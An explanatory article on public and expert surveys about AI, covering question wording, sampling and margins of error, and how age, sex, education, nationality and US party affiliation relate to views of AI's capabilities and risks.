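# Who believes what about AI: how age, politics, profession and experience relate to views of its capability and risk

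## What do surveys of beliefs about AI measure?

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) measure what people expect AI systems to be able to do, what good or harm they expect from them, and what they want governments and companies to do in response. Pollsters ask thousands of ordinary adults short questions. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, has done so every year since 2022. Universities and forecasting groups ask smaller numbers of AI researchers, economists and policy specialists longer and more exact questions. The answers differ by age, sex, country, political party, profession and experience with AI. Most of the public data come from the United States, and patterns among Americans may not hold elsewhere.

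A percentage from any of these surveys means little until one knows the exact question and who answered it.

### Four kinds of belief

"Are people worried about AI?" runs together things that researchers measure separately.

A *capability belief* is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the same people repeatedly, asked for the highest score any AI model will reach by a given date on FrontierMath, a set of problems of the kind that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. A *risk belief* is a belief about how likely or how severe the harms from AI are. Surveys can measure it most bluntly by asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a milder question, with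 a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for human society.

A *sentiment question* asks how people feel, not what they predict. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asks Americans to rate how "concerned or worried" they are about possible outcomes of further AI development, from "not at all" to "extremely". A *policy preference* is a view about what someone should do. The sample item in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asks how strongly respondents agree that AI requires regulation.

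A person can be high on one of these and low on another. The cleanest demonstration comes from a small study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the numbers to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both camps expected AI that outperforms humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100: the sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Yet the sceptics put the risk to humanity from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. Anyone who had measured only their capability beliefs would have reported no disagreement at all. (Over a thousand years the two camps came back together, at 30% and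 40% for a wider set of disasters, so a good part of the quarrel was about timing.)

People can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that in a June 2025 survey that asked about risks and benefits separately, 57% rated the risks to society as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. A single scale from "opportunity" to "risk" can't record both ratings, so that 15% would probably choose a point near the middle, alongside people who expect AI to change very little.

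Some risk questions are also conditional. For certain questions, AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher takes this as given. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10% to the conditional question, but their overall estimate of the risk would be 5% (leaving aside disasters from weaker systems).

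Survey respondents also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked American adults what first came to mind when they thought of it. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction. Someone who pictures a chatbot is answering a rather different question from someone who pictures a science-fiction robot, and survey totals combine their answers.

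### Who answers

Pollsters who want to describe a whole population usually prefer a *probability panel*, a standing group they recruit by drawing homes or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew, for example, mails invitations to random addresses from the postal service's files. An *opt-in panel* takes volunteers, typically people who clicked on an advertisement or signed up to earn rewards.

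Random recruitment makes it possible to calculate a *margin of error*, the distance from the true figure within which about 95 of 100 repeated samples would fall if only chance affected the results. For a share near 50%, the margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, which gives a margin of 1.4 points. The published margin is 1.6 because weighting (explained below) reduces precision. Subgroups have larger margins because they have fewer respondents. The margin was 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30 and 3.0 for the 1,290 aged 65 or over. The margin for the *gap* between two groups is larger than either group's own margin. It is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, about 5.2 points here, so a 4-point difference between the youngest and oldest adults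 in this survey could easily be due to chance.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. It leaves out *nonresponse bias*, the distortion that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Of the panel members Pew invited in February 2026, 87% responded, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts losses at earlier stages, was 3%. Only 12% of people had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of those invited from it had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who agreed were still active.

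Pollsters partly correct for unrepresentative samples by *weighting* the answers. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but 14% of the respondents, each of their answers counts about 1.4 times. Pew weights by age, sex, education, race, party, religion, past voting, frequency of internet use and other characteristics. The method works to the extent that the under-30s who answered think like those who did not. If people who find AI interesting are more likely to fill in surveys, within every age group and both parties, they will still be overrepresented after weighting by age and party.

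Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 Americans, with reliable government figures on 28 matters such as health, work and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults aged 18 to 29, it was 3.6 and 11.2 points. All three probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, a sign that civic-minded people are more likely to join panels.

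That last figure matters when reading surveys about AI and the young. Part of the cause is that some people click through surveys for the reward, often under a false age. In one opt-in experiment, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel and got 3%, the same as in every other age group. An opt-in sample can therefore show an age gap that doesn't exist, especially on rare opinions. Those comparisons date from 2021 to 2024, and *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that AI-driven fraud is making opt-in surveys even more vulnerable.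 In election polling, however, they can do about as well as probability samples.

Surveys of AI experts can't sample random addresses, and no register of experts exists, so researchers compile a list from conference papers, citations or employers and invite the people on it. The list may represent experts poorly, and the people who accept may differ from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues checked for the second problem. Of the experts they invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with limited resources, many of whose members treat AI as a grave threat. Among those who responded, the share was 28%. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, the overall results changed little, which suggests that the uneven response from these two groups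 did not distort them much.

Survey results are harder to correct when people decline to take part because of the opinion being studied. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its largest survey, and 2,778 took part. Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined after reading questions he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Nobody knows how many others declined for the same reason.

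### How wording and format change the answer

People are more likely to give an answer when the survey lists it as an option. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a Pew poll that asked American voters after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. Of the voters shown the list, 8% gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words.

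The same caution applies to AI. When Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words, 27% cited the erosion of human abilities and connections, 17% loss of control over the technology and 9% lost jobs, according to a summary by New Space Economy (2025). More of this group may worry about jobs than the 9% who mentioned them, because an open question records what is foremost in people's minds, not everything they would agree is a problem if asked directly. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment based on this distinction, in which some participants read about an AI tool in use and say what might go wrong, while others read about a specific failure and judge how likely it is.

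The format of a question can greatly change the probability people give, so asking for a probability may be less rigorous than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the American public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them the odds of some familiar events (such as death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000) and having them answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still shown. They may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may just have been using the numbers on the form to say "very unlikely".

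The public's extinction percentages are therefore poor evidence of how afraid people are. Comparisons between groups who answered in the same format are more reliable, though still imperfect, since people at ease with probabilities may be less affected by the format. The results also depend on which average is reported. In a Rethink Priorities survey that asked for the same kind of forecast, the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%.

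Verbal scales spare respondents from having to give numbers, but people can mean different things by the same words. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at around 15%. Many people who consider themselves alarmed would give a lower figure. The wording of the question also matters. A hypothetical respondent, asked openly what troubles her about AI, might say that children will stop learning to write. Asked for the probability of extinction, she might answer 2% or one in a million, depending on the response format. Asked how serious a threat extinction from AI is, she might choose "very serious" because extinction would be very serious if it happened. These answers are consistent with one another, but pollsters could draw different conclusions about her views depending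 on which question they asked.

People with less education are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, so asking whether they agree that "AI requires regulation" can inflate support for regulation, and by more in some groups than in others. Most people will also support regulation when the question mentions no drawbacks, but mentioning one can lower support for a policy. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

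### What "predicts" means

A trait predicts a belief if knowing the trait helps in guessing the belief. This does not mean that the trait causes the belief. The belief may influence the trait, as when someone who dislikes AI avoids chatbots, or something else may cause both.

Researchers deal with part of this by adjusting for differences between groups, such as education. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, and that in both groups 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates are optimistic about AI. Then 44% of group A and 36% of group B are optimistic, a *raw gap* of 8 points. The *adjusted gap*, which compares graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates, is zero.

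Gaps between groups sometimes remain after researchers adjust for other characteristics. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of Asian American adults expected AI to affect them positively, against 21% of White adults. Higher earners were also more hopeful than lower earners, so income might have explained the difference, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for gender, age, income and education. Adjustment can also hide part of a real difference. If being male leads people to use AI more, and using it makes them like it, then comparing only men and women with equal use leaves out the part of the gap that comes from use. Whether to use the raw or the adjusted gap depends on the research question.

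Age differences need careful interpretation because a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who answer the same survey in 2026 differ in both their stage of life and their generation. An *age effect* comes from the stage of life, and people grow out of it. A *generation effect* comes from when people were born and grew up, and it stays with them as they age. A *period effect* comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as the release of a new product. If today's 25-year-olds are gloomier about AI because they are young, they should become less gloomy by the time they are 45, whereas a generation effect would persist.

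One survey cannot separate the effects of age and generation. Repeated surveys only partly solve this, because birth year is always survey year minus age. Researchers have to add an outside assumption, for example that people's stage of life changes little in a couple of years. Under that assumption, some period effects are easy to spot. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans who had heard at least a little about AI chatbots rose in every age group, and eighteen months is too short for aging to explain the rise.

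### How much of the disagreement a gap explains

A large gap between groups can leave most of the disagreement between individuals untouched. For a yes-or-no question and a trait that splits people into two groups, the share of all the differences between individuals that the trait accounts for, the *variance explained*, is

w(1 − w)d² / p(1 − p)

where w is one group's share of the population, d is the gap between the groups and p is the overall share saying yes, all written as fractions. The bottom line, p(1 − p), is the total variance of a yes-or-no answer, which is greatest when opinion splits evenly. The top line is the variance that would remain if everyone held exactly their own group's average view.

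In a hypothetical survey, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about AI, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. The 20-point gap is large enough to make a headline. Here w is 0.5, d is 0.2 and p is 0.5, so the numerator is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, the denominator is 0.25, and group membership explains 4% of the variance. Two people picked at random, one from each group, would give the same answer 48% of the time. In another 16% of pairs, the person from the group that leans yes would say no and the other would say yes. If one group were only 5% of the population, with the same gap and p still about 0.5, group membership would explain less than 1% of the variance.

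Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. A 20-point gap matters to a campaigner because it can decide a referendum. It is little help in guessing what a particular colleague thinks, because knowing the colleague's group raises the chance of a correct guess only from 50% to 60%.

Forecasts vary because individual forecasters are uncertain and because they disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in their experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Profession, party or age can explain some of the disagreement but none of each expert's own uncertainty.

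## Do age, sex, education and country predict views of AI?

### Age

In 2021 older Americans were more worried about AI than younger ones, as most people would have guessed. The pattern grew stronger for three years and then fell apart. Since 2021 Pew has asked a sentiment question: does the increased use of AI in daily life make people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally? Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down by age the share who are more concerned than excited:

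| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The oldest group led the youngest by 12 points in 2021, 20 in 2024 and 4 in June 2026. The 4-point gap in the latest survey, which had 3,488 respondents, may be due to chance. In Pew's February survey, the margin of error for a gap between the youngest and oldest groups was roughly 6 points.

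Concern about AI changed in two age groups. It rose sharply among under-30s after 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell three years in a row, from 59% to 47%, and they are now the least concerned group. Pew comments on the rise among the young but does not explain the fall among the middle-aged, which is nearly as large.

Many people who were aged 18 to 29 in both 2024 and 2026 must have become concerned in that time, because new people entering the age group surely can't explain the whole rise. The group spans twelve birth years, and about two of those left and two entered between 2024 and 2026. If everyone who left had been unconcerned and everyone who entered was concerned, the share who were concerned would have risen by about 17 points. It rose by 16, and the real difference between those leaving and those entering was surely much smaller. The rise is therefore a period effect, but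 one mostly limited to the young.

Older people are still slightly less excited about AI than younger people. In 2026, 11% of under-30s and 4% of over-65s were more excited than concerned, down from 25% and 11% in 2021.

Young adults were the most pessimistic about AI's future effects in Pew's February 2026 survey. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The share expecting a negative effect on themselves was 37% in the younger group and 28% in the older group.

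Part of that gap exists because older people were more often unsure. Among those 65 and over, 21% were unsure about the effect on society and 29% about the effect on themselves, compared with 8% and 12% of under-30s. Among those who gave a definite answer, 52% of under-30s and 44% of the oldest group expected harm to society. The gap on personal harm was only three points, at 42% and 39%. Americans over 65 are the most likely to say they feel concerned but the least likely to predict harm to society, which suggests that the two questions measure different things.

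The broad "under 30" group may also hide differences between its younger and older members. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports a January 2026 poll that made Americans choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. A 23-point gap between neighbouring age groups is suspiciously large, and another pollster should replicate it before anyone tries to explain it. If the result holds up, the pessimism is concentrated among people who are leaving school or college and looking for first jobs, and "young adults" is too broad a category to describe them.

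### Are the young worried about jobs?

Job prospects are the obvious explanation, and Pew's figures allow a rough test. In 2024 and June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Age | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Share expecting fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
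| 18–29 | +16 points | +12 points | 73% |
| 30–49 | +4 | +8 | 74% |
| 50–64 | −9 | +3 | 72% |
| 65 and over | 0 | +5 | 63% |

The changes fit the explanation fairly well. Pessimism about jobs and concern both rose most among under-30s, and the other three age groups rank in the same order on both measures. This is weak evidence, because the rankings of four groups would match by chance one time in 24.

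Across age groups, expectations of job losses match poorly with broader worries about AI. Under-30s are no more likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, yet they are the most likely to expect harm to society. Over-65s are the least likely to expect job losses but the most likely to feel concerned. The 50-to-64 group grew slightly more pessimistic about jobs while becoming much less concerned overall.

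The jobs explanation could still hold if the same forecast matters more to a person with forty years of work ahead. That seems plausible, but Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole rather than people's own prospects. A better test would ask people how likely they are to lose work or fail to find it, then see whether the young are still gloomier than older people with the same expectation.

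Besides their concerns about jobs, adults under 30 largely think AI will make creativity and connection harder to find, according to Pew Research Center. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of them think chatbots hurt their own creativity, while a quarter think chatbots help it.

The age gap may have flattened only in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that in spring 2025, older adults were more inclined towards concern than younger adults in 18 of 25 countries. The most striking gap was in Greece, where 59% of adults aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, against 18% of those under 35 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). The American gap was already one of the smaller ones.

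### Men and women

American women are less optimistic about AI than American men. In the February 2026 survey, 29% of men and 17% of women thought AI would affect them positively over 20 years, while 27% of men and 33% of women thought it would affect them negatively. For society, 22% of men and 11% of women expected a positive effect, while 36% of men and 43% of women expected a negative one.

Men and women differ more in their positive answers about AI (gaps of 12 and 11 points) than in their negative ones (6 and 7 points). Women were more often unsure how AI would affect them personally (22%, against 16% of men). Sex is still a weak predictor of any one person's answers. It explains about 2% of the variance in whether someone expects to benefit personally, and about 0.5% of the variance in whether someone expects harm to society.

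Still, the difference between men and women appears repeatedly. Gottfried and colleagues note that it also appears among teenagers and AI experts. An older study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, covered medical diagnosis, driverless cars and AI in general. Men saw less risk than women in all three, after adjustment for political outlook and demographic traits.

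The explanation with the best experimental support is that women are, on average, more cautious about risk of any kind. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes a study by the political scientist Beatrice Magistro and four co-authors, who surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians. They measured caution by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain money shows a dislike of risk.

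They also varied what respondents learned about AI's effect on employment. Men and women supported AI about equally when job gains were guaranteed, but women became significantly more sceptical when the gains were uncertain. Magistro concludes that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". This is useful evidence because an experiment, unlike a plain survey, can show what changes the gap. However, it covers only economic gains, and people may object to AI for reasons unrelated to jobs.

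Asked how far AI's risks outweigh its benefits, men in the same study averaged 4.38 and women 4.87 on a ten-point scale, according to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*. Press coverage described this half-point gap as an 11% difference, which is easy to misread as 11 percentage points. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* adds that the data came from an opt-in panel in November 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

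Occupation is a second possible explanation for the gap. Women hold fewer technical jobs, and Magistro and her co-authors count exposure to AI's possible harms as part of the explanation. But occupation can't explain the whole gap, because women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs that it threatens, as Fortune (2026) reports from the same research. Women also don't worry more about every kind of harm. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, found that men scored slightly higher than women on fear of being replaced at work and slightly lower on fear of machines revolting.

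Women may view AI more negatively than men partly because they are less confident with technology. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women reported more anxiety about AI, less knowledge of it and less positive attitudes. In Pew's February survey, 22% of men and 15% of women were highly confident using chatbots. These are correlations, so low confidence could be a cause of negative attitudes or a result of them. Two other findings are evidence against confidence as the main cause. Men and women differ even among AI experts, who presumably don't lack confidence, and women in the United States remain more negative although the overall gap in chatbot use there has closed.

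*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. The gaps in personal use of AI were widest among young people who were good with digital tools and worried about AI's effects on society, with women more than 45 points behind men. Worry about society also predicted women's use better than men's. Men and women with similar worries may act on them differently, which would explain part of the gap in use but not why more women worry.

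Trust in AI seems to me too close to perceived risk to explain the gap between men and women. People who trust AI more nearly always see less risk in it, so finding that men trust it more would mostly restate the gap. Trust in governments or companies is a more useful candidate explanation because it is a separate attitude, and it comes up again in the comparison of countries.

### Education, income, race and religion

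Better-off Americans are more hopeful about how AI will affect them personally. In February 2026, 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to affect them positively, against 17% of lower-income adults, a larger gap than the one between men and women. Views differ similarly by education. Research!America found college graduates more likely than others to see AI as a benefit, and Poushter and colleagues found less educated people more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries.

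But education, income, age and knowledge of AI are correlated, and raw gaps between groups can't separate their effects. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the research group Clearer Thinking, tried to separate them. In October 2025 the group recruited 403 Americans online and asked them to rate 16 possible problems, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons, on a scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". It then used a regression to predict each person's average rating from twelve traits at once, including age, sex, education, income, class, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI.

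Only two of the twelve traits were noticeably related to concern. Women were somewhat more concerned, and so were people who called themselves spiritual. Education, income, religiosity and knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. All twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance, but in a sample of this size, twelve traits unrelated to AI would explain about 3% by chance, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%.

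A sample of 403 volunteers can easily miss correlations weaker than about 0.14, so the study can't rule out small effects of education or income. Larger studies have found some such effects. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who chose one or the other, 57% said good. Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from 287 other survey items. University education pushed the predictions towards "good", as did using email and being comfortable with experts making decisions.

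The best predictor by a wide margin was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. This is partly expected, because AI is itself a technology. But Flanders and Nungsari rightly point out that people can view the two differently, since AI raises its own worries, such as surveillance or machines making decisions for people. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, the model with every predictor included ranked them correctly only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the science question, the figure was about 75%.

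Religious people are not consistently more or less favourable to AI than secular people. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views of AI. A group of religious traditionalists was the least favourable to AI, at 49%. Three other strongly religious groups were at 60% or 61%, above a very secular and cosmopolitan group at 54%. The most favourable group, at 62%, was also secular. Group membership accounted for 0.7% of the variance in opinion.

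The clearest racial difference in Pew's data is that Asian Americans are more optimistic about AI, and this remains true after adjustment. They were also more likely to expect AI to be good for society (30%, against 15% to 18% in the other groups). White, Black and Hispanic Americans differ much less from one another. Pew doesn't say what accounts for Asian Americans' greater optimism, and its survey covers only those who speak English.

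### Countries

Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Around half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. Mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country.

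According to the polling company Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and more excited about products that use it. Brazil fits this pattern poorly in Pew Research Center (2025), which found 48% of Brazilians mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. This may be because the questions differ. Ipsos asks about products and services, and it lets people say they are both excited and nervous. The previous year, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reported that 52% were excited and 53% nervous. A Brazilian could like AI products and still worry about how AI will affect daily life.

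**Wealth** does not explain the differences between countries in Pew's figures, although people often suggest that poor countries see opportunity where rich ones see a threat. South Korea and the United States are both rich but sit at opposite ends of the ranking. Brazil and Nigeria are both much poorer, but 48% of adults in Brazil are mainly concerned, compared with 24% in Nigeria (though a fifth of Nigerians gave none of the three answers). Wealth does predict awareness. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

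Flanders and Nungsari's data also show no steady rise or fall in favourable views of AI from traditional to secular countries. Four religious and traditional countries, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, had the most favourable average, at 66%. Ten mostly richer and more secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States, averaged 61%, and ten with a mixture of traits averaged 57%. The 66% figure needs some caution because it leaves out the many people in those four countries who had never heard of AI. The same four countries were also the least optimistic about science in general. Optimism about science is the best predictor of individual opinion almost everywhere else, so a trait that predicts opinion within countries may not explain the differences between them.

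**Trust in government** is a better predictor of views of AI. Greeks and Americans are among the most concerned about AI, and 22% of Greeks and 44% of Americans trust their country to regulate it effectively. That share is 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel. Among individuals too, those who are more enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their own country more to regulate it.

However, this is trust in the regulation of AI specifically, and people who like AI may see less that could go wrong with regulating it. General trust is a better test, but the results are mixed. In Flanders and Nungsari's model, people with more confidence in government than their compatriots could be less favourable to AI, after adjusting for the other variables. But in several groups, people who believed institutions were competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably. So trust probably matters,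 but AI would not necessarily become more popular if the government did.

The evidence on whether **media coverage** drives national differences is indirect. In many countries, the people who follow the news most closely are the least alarmed, the opposite of what one would expect if alarming stories were the cause. Among South Koreans who have heard a lot about AI, 39% are mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who have heard a little. Flanders and Nungsari likewise found that people who regularly use news, the internet and other channels were more favourable in most of the countries they studied, after adjustment for education and resources. Coverage could still influence opinion across a whole country, including among people who read little of it. Testing this would require measuring the tone of coverage in each country and checking whether opinion changed afterwards.

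Ipsos points instead to economic outlook, a reasonable guess that would fit countries where people associate new technology with rising incomes. But expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable view of AI, so this doesn't explain why that expectation is more common in some countries than in others.

The share of people mainly concerned about AI varies by 34 points across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, from South Korea at the low end to the United States and Italy at the high end. That range is far wider than the gap between men and women, even in the United Kingdom, where 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. But most countries are closer to the middle, and if each country counts equally, nationality explains about 4% of the variance in whether a person is mainly concerned. Age divides Greeks more than nationality divides any two countries. Greeks under 35 and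 Greeks over 50 differ by 41 points, and the younger group is much closer to the South Korean average than to the older group.

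## Does political orientation predict views of AI?

In the United States, party modestly predicts views of AI, but the direction has changed. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, and by September 2026 Democrats were more worried by a wide margin. This reversal is hard to explain if conservatives or liberals fear AI because of something lasting in their outlook.

### How the parties changed places

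The longest record comes from Pew's question about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.) Republicans were at 50% in 2025, down 9 points since 2023, which implies about 59% in 2023, 13 points above Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* gives a rounder gap of 15 points for both 2021 and 2023. By the middle of 2025, Republicans were no longer more concerned than Democrats. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* dates from the earlier period, and its finding might not hold for Americans today.

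By autumn 2026 the gap had reopened in the opposite direction, with Democrats more concerned than Republicans. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A survey for the Economist a few days earlier found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

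Neither poll repeats Pew's question, so some of the apparent change could come from the wording. Comparisons of the same measure over time are more reliable, and they also show a change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

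Confidence in those who control AI changed too. Gottfried and colleagues give the shares of each party with little or no confidence in the government and in companies:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
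| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those two surveys, and people's answers about the government depend partly on who runs it. Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

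The new gap in views of companies is harder to attribute to the change of president, because presidents don't run companies. The gap also doesn't appear in the national figure, which was 59% in both years.

How much do these gaps explain? In the AP-NORC poll the gap was 22 points. If the two parties are about equal in size, 65% of partisans thought AI was moving too fast, and the variance formula gives

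(0.25 × 0.22²) / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.05

Party therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance among partisans. That is more than sex explains (about 2% of the variance in whether someone expects to benefit from AI) and close to what nationality explains across Pew's 25 countries. Many people within each party still disagree with each other. A randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would agree about AI's pace 52% of the time, and in another 13% of pairs only the Republican would think it too fast.

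### Polls with almost no gap

Other recent surveys find little difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans how risky AI will be for society. Among Democrats, 48.7% chose one of the two highest risk ratings, as did 47.0% of Republicans. Answers differed far more by age, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 choosing one of these ratings, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

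The date of that survey resolves most of the conflict. The University of Wisconsin published it in June 2026, but the interviews took place in October 2025, four months after Pew had found the parties level. Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 volunteers that same month and found no significant relation between political alignment and overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports another 2025 poll in which Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect AI to hurt the economy (38% against 32%) and themselves (30% against 23%).

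Timing can't explain the results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys of largely the same people. In February and March 2026, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the United States over ten years to be negative. In June and July, the figures were 41% and 36%. With 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, the margin of error for the gap between the parties is about 7 points, so chance alone could produce the gap in either survey.

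Yet the same respondents, in the same weeks of June and July, disagreed sharply about other things:

| View, June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Negative for the accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
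| Negative for education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Negative for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Negative for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

Since the people and the dates are the same throughout, the topic must explain much of the variation in the gap between the parties. The gap is widest on the environment and regulation, which the parties disagreed about long before chatbots. It can disappear on topics without an older partisan dispute. In the spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to be good for medical research.

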